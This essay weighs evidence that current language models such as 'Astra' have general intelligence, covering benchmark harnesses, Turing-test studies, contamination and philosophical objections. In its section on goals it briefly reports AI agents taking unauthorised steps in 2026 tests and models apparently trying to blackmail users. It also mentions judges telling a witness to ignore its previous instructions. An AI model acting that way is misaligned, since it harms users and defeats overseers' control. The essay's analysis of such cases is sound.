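The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness. So on these games, keeping its earlier work helped Astra more than extra reasoning did.

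ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. But the human players could remember their thoughts from a moment earlier. Someone who forgot everything after each move, apart from a page of notes, would surely play worse without being any less intelligent. According to ARC Prize's description, the Provider Adapter's features don't supply any knowledge of the puzzles. The 99.9 per cent score therefore seems fairer for a comparison with people, as long as it is attributed to Astra with the Provider Adapter. The finding that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels also comes from tests with that adapter.

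In a third arrangement, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find its way, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. The human players had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. An employer may not care about the difference, but a judge comparing Astra with people would have to give the people a computer too.

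Comparisons between models can mislead when the models are tested with different harnesses. The Next Web reports that many outlets, itself included, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's figure came from the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued in July that the official harness understated what Sol could do. If tripling applied to the 7.8 per cent, Sol would have scored about 23 per cent, so Astra's lead is very large with either harness.

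ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

### Ten thousand agents and a mathematician

The Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits to an internal model and not to Astra, raises a different problem of attribution. It isn't obvious that a single run of that model could have found the proof. OpenAI used up to 10,000 agents at once, each a running copy of the model with a task. They worked for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, according to OpenAI's account in Willison's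 *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). A laboratory with 10,000 staff can do things that none of its members could do alone, and nobody credits each member with the abilities of the whole laboratory. It would be reasonable to judge the whole group of agents as one system, but then it must be compared with human institutions as well as individuals.

Some results come from a person and an AI system working together. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, some of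 which he can't yet fully explain. The result is strong evidence of what the two can do together but weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone, because choosing a promising approach may be one of the hardest parts of such a project.

This matters for any claim that rests on impressive results from different models. Someone who combined fluent conversation from one model, skill at new games from Astra and a great theorem from an unreleased model would be describing a machine that nobody has tested. OpenAI's stronger model can quite likely do most of what Astra can, but a judge should count that as a guess until those abilities are tested.

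### Evidence from conversation

Johnson describes the three levels of evidence for general intelligence that Chen and colleagues set out, each more demanding than the last. The Turing-test level covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues say the best LLMs have reached the Turing-test and expert levels, and they don't require the superhuman level for a system to count as generally intelligent.

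The most direct evidence at the Turing-test level comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Its second author, Benjamin Bergen, is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* Comment. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants to play the imitation game. In each round, a judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The systems replied after a delay that imitated human reading and typing times. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

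They tested two versions each of GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. One received little more than general information and an instruction to convince the judge that it was human. The other also received the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and mostly writes fewer than five words at a time. For comparison, they included the older model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

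| System | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% |

Judges found GPT-4.5 more convincing than the real people, choosing it as the human 73 per cent of the time. They would have chosen it about half the time if they had been unable to tell the difference, so they must have been relying on misleading signs. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the style of the language. Some took ELIZA for a person because they thought an AI would never be so rude.

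The two versions of GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and the same ability to reason, yet the one with the persona succeeded twice as often. The extra success therefore can't reflect a difference in intelligence. Jones and Bergen answer that LLMs are so flexible partly because they adapt easily to a role. They have a point, but people wrote the persona and selected it after trying five prompts on seven models.

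Turing forecast that by the year 2000 interrogators would be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time, a threshold that now looks low. GPT-4.5 passed it without the persona, and ELIZA reached 27 per cent among the online participants. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests how humanlike a system is and doesn't test intelligence directly. One of the better reasons interrogators had for judging a witness human was that it didn't know something.

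So a pass is moderate evidence of fluent conversation and weak evidence of anything more. Passing a harder version might be stronger evidence. Rapaport borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing by an expert, and asks whether any system has consistently passed many tests with many judges. Jones and Bergen found that the most accurate judges said something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Few judges did so, and knowing more about LLMs made no consistent difference to accuracy. We also can't infer from five minutes of small talk with GPT-4.5 how Astra would do under a day of questions from specialists.

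### Expert and superhuman results

Expert-level evidence, such as Astra's near-perfect FrontierMath score, is harder to fake. A judge can check the answers, and a system can't solve an equation with the well-chosen slang that may win over a stranger.

Since Chen and colleagues published their Comment, AI systems have produced results that might reach the superhuman level. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven great problems, said in September that the Navier–Stokes question had "apparently been settled", though its review will take years. Two Lean organisations certified the Riemann proof on 21 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Another of OpenAI's unreleased models proved the first half of a Clay problem about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning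 fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted this result on 10 November.

The physicists checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem, but they don't claim to fully understand the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that, in the Navier–Stokes case, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. The mismatch casts less doubt on the theorem than on whether anyone can learn from the paper how the system reached it.

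The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint he believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, it shows enormous skill and stamina, but perhaps not the kind of new idea that "revolutionary" suggests.

Even if all of these results deserve the label "superhuman", they come from one subject. The three levels rank evidence by difficulty, not by breadth, which is what "general" refers to. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a system can try thousands of flawed arguments and keep only the one that passes the proof checker Lean. Nurses and trial lawyers have no such checker, and they can't try a thousand approaches on the same patient or jury. A system could therefore be superhuman at proving theorems and unreliable at work that people find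 much easier. Competent results in ten unrelated fields may be better evidence of general intelligence than a solution to another Clay problem.

### From results to a conclusion

Tim Maudlin and Alfredo Vannacci, two critics of the Comment, describe its reasoning as an inference to the best explanation, which means believing the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain all the evidence. Doctors often reason this way when they make a diagnosis. Many illnesses could cause a patient's fever, and many others could cause the rash, but measles would explain both, as well as why the patient's brother fell ill last week.

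Memorised answers might explain an LLM's exam results, imitation might explain its conversation, and hidden human help might explain an impressive demonstration. Each explains only part of the evidence, whereas general competence would explain all of it, including success on problems that nobody had solved before. The inference to general competence gets stronger as the range of results grows, because the sceptic needs more separate explanations. But a judge must also consider how well each explanation accounts for the system's failures.

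Patrick Lin, commenting on Daily Nous after a quick look at the Comment, thought its argument depended crucially on behaviourism, which he considered a huge liability. Strict behaviourism holds that being intelligent just *is* behaving in certain ways. An inference to the best explanation doesn't require that view. A doctor can infer measles from a rash without claiming that measles is a rash, and Chen and colleagues can likewise treat behaviour as a sign of something that produces it.

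Chen and colleagues also argue that it would be unfair to demand more evidence of general intelligence from a machine than from a person. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and usually on far less evidence than we now have from LLMs.

We credit people with general intelligence on very little evidence from each person because we already know a great deal about people in general. Suppose you think that 999 adults in 1,000 have general intelligence. When you meet a stranger, the odds that they have it are 999 to 1 before they say a word, so a short conversation hardly has to add anything. If your starting odds for a new kind of machine are 1 to 100, and the same conversation has a likelihood ratio of 10, you end up at 1 to 10. The different verdicts don't reveal a double standard, because you gave the conversation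 the same weight in both cases.

A second reason we need less evidence to judge people is that human abilities come in familiar combinations. Someone who passes a law exam can almost certainly follow a film, learn a colleague's name and remember next month what happened today. We have seen this in so many people that we don't test for it. LLMs combine abilities in unfamiliar ways. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories. The same exam result therefore supports fewer conclusions about an LLM's other abilities.

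This answers the charge of unfairness without settling the dispute in the sceptics' favour. Chen and colleagues can accept that we need more evidence for machines and reply that they have supplied it. Starting odds of 1 to 100 are no obstacle if the results are 10,000 times more probable given general competence than given any rival explanation. So the parity claim supports the argument less than it seems to, and the argument depends on how large that ratio is.

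### Does it matter how the system came about?

Maudlin's objection is about what information a judge may use. He argues that when we see someone solve a problem, the fact that they are human and aren't secretly using a phone is relevant to whether the solution shows intelligence. He denies that using this information is a bias, because an inference to the best explanation should take account of everything we know. In the case of LLMs, we know that engineers built them and that they never grew up or went to school.

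Maudlin compares the situation to buying fruit. In a shop, a quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if you knew that many people had spent a long time making imitation fruit. He would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence than a computer that behaved the same way, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

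The likelihood rule clearly supports his claim that a system's origins are evidence. A sign loses its value when something other than its usual cause would produce it anyway, as a wet street is no sign of rain on a morning when the cleaning lorry comes round. Engineers trained LLMs on a huge amount of human writing, so we should expect them to sound like intelligent people whether or not they are intelligent. This applies most strongly to conversation, and it is a good reason to give Jones and Bergen's result for GPT-4.5 less weight than we would give the same result from an alien who had never read a human sentence.

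The objection that a system is merely imitating intelligence applies much less to problems whose answers we can check. The proof checker Lean will reject a text that merely looks like a proof. Imitation can still help a system find a proof, since mathematicians also learn by imitating their teachers. But imitation alone doesn't explain the success, so a sceptic has to say what else the system is doing.

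The fruit comparison also assumes that a system's origin can rule out intelligence, which Chen and colleagues deny. A real apple must have grown, but a chemist can make something sweet that never grew. If intelligence is like sweetness, a system's origin may affect how carefully we check it, but can't disqualify it if it passes. Maudlin's own criterion is similarity in how a system works, so its origin is only a clue, and direct evidence about its workings should be able to outweigh that clue.

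Maudlin goes further in reply to the commenter krell_154, who asked whether extremely good performance could ever be enough to show intelligence. He answered "No, of course not", because a lookup table, his imagined machine with ready-made answers, could perform just as well. He added that LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs and still be of a practical size. That is a proof only if we already know that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Even if an unintelligent system can perform well, good results could still make intelligence very probable without guaranteeing it. Nearly all our beliefs about the world rest on evidence that falls short of a guarantee.

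Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as two black boxes and judge both by their outputs. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that this symmetry is fictitious. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, he says, so we have no other explanation for what people do and can fairly attribute it to intelligence. But we do know how LLMs work, because people designed them to predict the next piece of text by statistical optimisation. He thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what they do, and that it doesn't involve understanding or intelligence. He doesn't think AGI is impossible, but he would want evidence that the mechanism can't fully account for what a system does.

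In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, Vannacci adds that an LLM can be complex without being mysterious. We may be unable to trace how it produced a particular sentence, but we know its architecture and what its designers trained it to do.

The first of three problems with this argument is that "it predicts the next piece of text" describes weak and strong models equally well. GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4 on the ten-ability test, although both learned to predict text. The description doesn't explain why one solves problems that the other can't. To explain that, we would need to know what each network learned to do in order to predict well, which its designers didn't write. Similarly, we may know that a school trains its pupils to pass exams without knowing how a particular pupil does long division.

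The same behaviour can be explained both by a mechanism and by intelligence. If neuroscientists one day explained every move of a chess champion by the firing of her neurons, she would still be good at chess, and their explanation would show how she plays so well. Vannacci credits people with intelligence partly because we lack such an explanation, so his argument seems to imply that people would lose their claim to intelligence if neuroscientists found one. He could reply that humans keep that claim because the concept comes from the human case, but then his argument would no longer depend on our ignorance about the brain.

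Finally, no machine could meet his condition as he states it, because everything a machine does, including anything it does intelligently, results from its mechanism. The condition becomes reasonable if "mechanism" means something narrower, such as recombining stored passages of text. It then requires evidence that a system does more than that, which researchers can look for.

Vannacci is still right that we stand in a different position towards LLMs than towards people, but the difference gives us more evidence for judging LLMs. Researchers can change the activity inside a network and watch how its answers change, which they can rarely do with a human brain. In a reply on Daily Nous, the philosopher Cameron Buckner says that researchers can responsibly attribute something like algorithms to LLMs on the basis of such work. Chen and colleagues would have to give up their conclusion if a model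 turned out to contain little except stored answers, while Maudlin and Vannacci would have less reason to resist it if the model contained general methods for solving problems.

### When the problems leak

The most practical lesson from Maudlin's objection is that contamination can inflate test scores. Contamination occurs when test problems or their solutions reach a system before the test. A model trained on the answers can get full marks without any skill, just as a person with a stolen answer sheet can.

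An invented example shows how much this can matter. A system solves 8 out of 10 problems that their authors have never published. If the system has general competence, suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of solving each problem. If it can only retrieve answers from its training material, suppose it has a 20 per cent chance, because a few of the problems resemble old ones. Each success is then four times as probable under competence (0.8/0.2), and each failure is four times as probable under retrieval. Eight successes and two failures give a likelihood ratio of

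4⁸ ÷ 4² = 4⁶ = 4,096

A judge who started at odds of 1 to 100 against competence would now be at about 41 to 1 in favour.

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the problems had leaked, and that retrieval would then also succeed 80 per cent of the time. The probability of exactly 8 successes out of 10 is about 0.302 when each has an 80 per cent chance, and about 0.00007 when each has a 20 per cent chance. So under retrieval the probability of the result is

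0.1 × 0.302 + 0.9 × 0.00007 ≈ 0.0303

Under competence it is still 0.302, so the ratio falls to about 10. A fairly small doubt about the test has removed almost all of its value, and the same judge ends up at odds of 1 to 10, still thinking competence is improbable.

| Chance of a leak | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 |
| 0.1% | about 800 |
| 1% | about 98 |
| 10% | about 10 |

A longer test of the same kind wouldn't help. The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the chance that the whole set had leaked, because a leak would explain a high score just as well. If that chance is 10 per cent, the ratio can't exceed 10, even if the system solves 800 problems out of 1,000. A second set of problems from different authors would help a great deal, as long as a leak of one set didn't make a leak of the other more likely. Two such sets, each with a 10 per cent chance of a leak, would give a ratio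 of about 100.

A judge should put less effort into collecting more scores and more into finding out where the test problems have already appeared. It's best to write the problems after the model's training has ended and to use each set only once. A tester who runs a model on its maker's servers has to send the problems there, so even a careful test can expose them to later models. Systems can also practise on public examples in the same format, which falls well short of seeing the answers but makes a supposedly unfamiliar task more familiar.

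The Navier–Stokes proof shows how hard it can be to estimate the chance of a leak. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year and kept their drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on the drafts and got no answer, though he made no accusation. The Pioneer reports that OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before its release, but couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. OpenAI later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way".

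Outsiders have only the company's word for this, so they have to estimate for themselves how likely a leak was and what it could have contained. The results Buckmaster and Alpöge released in September concerned related equations, so their drafts may have contained a promising approach but probably not OpenAI's finished proof. A system that turned someone else's approach into such a difficult proof would deserve less credit for originality, but it could hardly have done so by retrieval alone.

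## Objections that test results can answer

Someone who says a model is "only a parrot" may expect it to fail on problems unlike any it has seen, and would then have reason to reconsider if it solved them. Or they may mean that no number of successes would count as intelligence. Many objections to Chen and colleagues come in both versions, and people switch between them without noticing. A judge can find out which version an objector holds by asking what result would change their mind. If the objector can name one, the judge can often check it against what models have done since 2025.

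### New problems

The "stochastic parrot" objection takes its name from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues. Johnson describes it as the claim that LLMs merely recombine patterns from their training data without genuine understanding, and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues reply that the evidence increasingly disconfirms this.

Testing this objection requires problems whose answers no model can have read. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions that had come up in their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). That first round was an informal experiment, and nobody graded the attempts. The second was a proper benchmark, in which the organisers tested four systems on ten more problems (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). The systems were OpenAI's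 ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses that university teams had built around publicly available models. Two or three mathematicians then refereed the proofs.

For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof rated "essentially flawless" or "requires minor revisions", the top two categories. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, warns that this isn't a score of 70 per cent for any single system. It also discloses that nine of its authors had developed or led one of the four systems.

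The combined figure is good enough for judging the parrot objection, but much less useful for assessing how capable a particular system is. If the objection is that LLMs must fail on new problems, one sound proof of an unpublished result counts against it, whichever system wrote it. Successes that companies choose to announce can also refute the claim that LLMs never solve new problems, but they don't show how often a system fails. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses this by testing models on a random sample of conjectures that human mathematicians have made.

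Several readers of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* put forward a more careful version of this objection, that LLMs can interpolate between examples they have seen but can't extrapolate beyond them. One reader could easily imagine an LLM writing a Beatles song in the style of Webern, but saw no reason to expect an original proof or "Eleanor Rigby". AI systems have since produced original proofs, so at least that part of the prediction has failed.

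Another reader, whose book discusses these issues, doubts that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is still useful for networks as large as LLMs. One way to define interpolation is as staying within the range of the training examples on every measurable feature. With 1,000 random examples, a new one falls within the range of a single feature 99.8 per cent of the time, because it falls outside only if it is the highest or lowest of the 1,001. With 10 independent features, it falls within all ten ranges 98 per cent of the time. With 10,000, the chance is about two in a billion. Real features are not independent, which raises the chance, but by a standard like this nearly everything an LLM does with new input is extrapolation.

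The remaining objection is that the methods AI uses are not new. Early in 2026, researchers used AI to answer several questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Leiter Reports quoted their admission that the right expert could easily have answered any of them. Later results were much harder, though Witten's remark about Yang–Mills suggests that even there the ideas were mostly old. But most mathematicians also spend their careers applying known techniques to new problems, and nobody accuses them of mere repetition. The reader who first raised interpolation on Leiter Reports conceded that it accounts for most of what people do, including in science. So the objection no longer shows that AI lacks general intelligence. It may still hold for revolutionary ideas, but Chen and colleagues don't require those for general intelligence.

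### Statistical approximation

Three critics answered the Comment in *Nature* with a letter called *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. They were Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist; Valerio Capraro, who studies human behaviour; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised LLMs for years. In a longer version of the letter, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of mistaking ever better approximations of intelligence for intelligence itself.

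They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. Benchmarks are poor evidence of this because developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on similar material, and because the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, but nobody concludes from this that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

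The pigeon example is good, but it also helps Chen and colleagues. We can find out how little the pigeons learned by giving them other tasks, such as recognising a person from a description or predicting what the person will do next. If two processes differ in flexibility, they will produce different behaviour on some task, and a wide enough set of tests should reveal the difference.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter's definition in support of the original meaning. But that definition doesn't depend on how an agent earns its rewards. Under it, a system could be disqualified for failing in too many environments, but not for being "only statistical approximation".

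They do claim that current systems fail, citing a lack of persistent goals, trouble with long chains of reasoning, sensitivity to the wording of a request, and heavy dependence on people to set up tasks and correct the results. Some of their other evidence is weaker. For example, they cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, but a small gain wouldn't show that AI lacks intelligence, because a firm can get little out of a very clever employee if it doesn't know how to use them.

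In 2025 Marcus argued in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that nobody would solve physics with systems that couldn't manage the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. The puzzle is old and has a well-known method, so failing it has little to do with novelty. The length of the task is a better explanation, because the shortest solution takes 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves and one slip can ruin it. A system that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time would complete all 255 only about 8 per cent of the time (0.99²⁵⁵). At 99.9 per cent per move, it would succeed about 77 per cent of the time. So a failure like this can reflect a small rate of error rather than a missing ability, and a small improvement can make it disappear.

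The three critics write that they see no evidence that any system has met the original standards, which implies that a system could meet them. Someone could set up a system once, without tuning it for any particular work, and give it several unfamiliar jobs for some months. If it kept track of what it was trying to do, noticed most of its own mistakes and did about as well as a competent person, it would meet every standard the critics name and so refute them. Astra's success with unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3 is a step in that direction, but those games are short and have fixed rules. If the critics still called a system that passed this test a mere approximation, that would be a different objection, which no result could answer.

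### World models

Some critics hold that LLMs lack the representations of their physical environment that real understanding requires. A system might, for example, describe a room well without keeping track of where anything in it is. Chen and colleagues reply, in a passage that Ali Hasan quotes on Daily Nous, that a world model "requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". By that standard, a system that can predict what would happen if you pulled out the bottom book of a pile has, to that extent, a model of piles of books.

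Hasan points out that this conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room argument, which no prediction could answer. It is still a demanding standard for what a system can do, and some impressive systems fail it. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. It gave almost perfect directions for ordinary trips, but when they closed 1 per cent of the streets, its accuracy dropped to about 67 per cent. The map they reconstructed from its answers included streets that don't exist.

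In a more encouraging study from 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then showed that they could read the position of the pieces from the activity inside it. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's next moves changed to suit it.

Both networks were small and specialised, so neither result necessarily applies to Astra. But it is hard to see how Astra could have worked out the rules of unfamiliar games without something like a model of each game. LLMs have had more trouble with pictures. According to a commenter on Leiter Reports, the statistician Gary Smith asked all the current LLMs early in 2026 to draw a possum with five body parts labelled. They drew good possums, but the labels were more or less random, with "ear" pointing to a foot, for example. Another commenter, who works on computer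 vision, thought developers had simply added vision to models that had learned from text, and expected the models to pass this test within one to three years.

Chen and colleagues have therefore picked a sensible test, but a general claim that LLMs pass it is premature, because a system can have a good model of one thing and none of another. The New York network shows that getting ordinary cases right is weak evidence for or against a good model, because the difference between having one and lacking one appears only when something changes.

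### Bodies

According to the University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, infants begin to learn through touch, movement, imitation and shared attention, and this experience grounds their later abstract reasoning. If such grounding were necessary, a system that had never had a body should be bad at abstract reasoning. But LLMs are best at mathematics, which is about as abstract as reasoning gets. An objector can answer that the models get their grounding from the people who wrote the training text. That may be true, but it would mean that a system can get the benefit of a body without having one.

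Chen and colleagues instead argue from examples: the disembodied alien, Stephen Hawking, a brain kept alive in a vat, and an entity that answers any question accurately but never moves. These examples make it plausible that something could *have* general intelligence without moving, but they don't show that it could *acquire* general intelligence without ever having had a body. Hawking had an ordinary childhood, and most people who imagine a brain in a vat probably imagine one that was once in a body.

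Will Conner argues on Daily Nous that the Comment misses why people think a body matters. As he understands it, they think general intelligence requires getting feedback from an environment and adapting to it. He also finds the charge of anthropocentrism unfair, since many of the same people call some molluscs intelligent. Conner is right that the Comment doesn't address the argument about feedback, but a system can get feedback without a body. For example, a coding agent runs a program, reads the error message, changes a line and tries again.

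*The data black hole at the center of AI* contains evidence for both sides. People who are blind or deaf take in much less sensory information than others but are just as intelligent. This suggests that no single stream of sensory data is essential, although they still touch things and move around. But a person can learn to control almost any robot arm remotely within hours, while AI systems still can't perform complex, open-ended physical tasks after millions of hours of demonstrations. Sceptics who expected disembodied training to produce clumsy robots have been right so far. Whether that counts against general intelligence depends on whether the definition includes motor skill.

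Brian Leiter, the philosopher and law professor who runs Leiter Reports, makes a related prediction about law. LLMs train on the opinions that judges write, which leave out reasons that are often decisive in appeals. He says that law professors have found that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. Anyone can test this objection by comparing a model's decisions with those of a court. The missing reasons would also explain why a system might do better in mathematics than in law, since a written proof is supposed to contain everything that matters.

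### Goals

Chen and colleagues concede that present LLMs don't form independent goals or start acting unprompted, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. They use the example of the Oracle of Delphi to argue that this doesn't matter.

Conner thinks this is far too quick, and writes that he would press a student for "significantly more detail and argument". Someone who shares his view that general intelligence requires forming new goals won't agree that the Oracle has it, so the example assumes what it is supposed to show. The Comment adds that people tend to conflate intelligence and autonomy because humans have both, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility. Conner replies that neither remark is a reason to think general intelligence can exist without autonomy.

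People who lose almost all initiative after damage deep in the brain would have been a more useful example than the Oracle, because they are real. Some may sit for hours doing nothing, yet answer questions sensibly and do well on intelligence tests when someone prompts them. It seems natural to say that they have lost their drive but kept their intelligence. Conner could reply that they formed goals for years before the injury and still have the underlying ability. The case therefore gives some reason to doubt his condition but doesn't settle the matter.

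Conner also goes too far when he says that his condition would make LLMs incapable of general intelligence even in principle. A system told once to run a shop would have to set itself hundreds of smaller goals that nobody had mentioned. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra even had to discover the goal of each game. So part of what Conner asks for can be tested, and systems have begun to do it. The remaining part is having an ultimate goal that nobody supplied. Wisdom of Crowds' *Just How Worried Should We Be About AI?* reports that the philosopher Henry Shevlin makes a similar distinction. He says that AI already has a kind of agency, though not yet the full kind that some sceptics are looking for.

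In several tests in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised steps. Andrew, a Daily Nous commenter, had already asked whether earlier episodes, in which models apparently tried to blackmail their users, were cases of agency. Another commenter replied that a chatbot that writes "Free me!" is only producing the sort of text it learned from. That reply is less convincing for an agent that acts as well as writes. But an unauthorised step is usually a means to an assigned end. A courier who drives through red lights to deliver a parcel by noon is pursuing the goal his employer gave him, in a way his employer didn't approve.

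Such behaviour is therefore decent evidence that agents pursue goals flexibly, but weak evidence that they have goals of their own. The evidence that they have their own goals would be stronger if an agent kept pursuing the same goal it hadn't been given across many unrelated tasks, especially when this made it do worse at what it had been told to do.

### Learning

Children learn a concept from a few examples, but LLMs need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that slow learning needn't mean less intelligence. They say a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. Elisa Freschi, who quotes this passage on Daily Nous, objects that it ignores the size of the difference.

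Leading models do train on far more language than a person encounters growing up. *The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes roughly 200 million words by the age of 18. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Ten trillion tokens is about 50,000 times as much language as the person encounters, and 200 trillion is about a million times as much.

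Chen and colleagues say the comparison ignores billions of years of evolutionary "pre-training", which gave the human brain useful biases before it learned anything. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* similarly argues that nobody learns to drive in thirty hours, because a learner driver has already spent about two decades learning how the world works.

*The data black hole at the center of AI* replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store what a model of several terabytes has learned. Evolution more likely supplied a good way of learning than the knowledge itself. Chen and colleagues can accept this, because their Comment claims only that evolution built in biases. But it still supports the objectors, who say that people have a better way of learning than LLMs do.

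Nor would larger models close the gap, if the usual formula is right. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was roughly

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides a computing budget between N and D in the best way, the middle term is about 0.82 times the last one. An infinitely large model would have no middle term. The last term could then grow to 1.82 times its size without making the loss any worse, which would allow the developer to cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. The essay rounds this to 10. Either figure is tiny beside 50,000, although a different kind of network might follow a different formula.

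How much this matters depends on the definition of general intelligence. If it means what a system can do now, the chess comparison works, and what it took to get there matters only to the developer. But Goertzel's early definition and DeepMind's levels both include learning new things. The slow chess master can also learn a new opening and still know it a month later. A present-day LLM can pick up a new pattern within a conversation, sometimes very quickly, but it typically loses the pattern afterwards, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage.

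David Duffy, also on Daily Nous, compares LLMs to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory, and doubts that such people lack general intelligence. His view of these people is hard to dispute. But we wouldn't expect someone with severe amnesia to master a new profession, and many people who use the term AGI expect a machine to do that. The objection that LLMs can't learn in this way has held up best of all those that imply predictions. A system that got steadily better at an unfamiliar job over six months, as a new employee does, without its maker retraining it, would largely answer the objection.

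### Confident error

LLMs sometimes "hallucinate", or present false information as true. Chen and colleagues reply that this is becoming less common and that people also have false memories, biases and illusions, which they often assert with confidence. The comparison with people fully answers the claim that error rules out intelligence, because by that standard no person would be intelligent.

The better objection concerns which errors a system makes and whether it can tell when it might be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) describes systems that combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make, even within one field. A Daily Nous commenter, nikolasdi, points out that a philosophy professor can usually tell you the limits of their own knowledge. He bets that the professor's actual mistakes would be where they said they might be, and says that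 an LLM's mistakes are completely unpredictable.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe evidence for this from a 2025 study in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently, even when the material included a warning that it was uncertain. The models in that study are now old, so the finding may not hold for Astra, but Astra could be tested for the same tendency.

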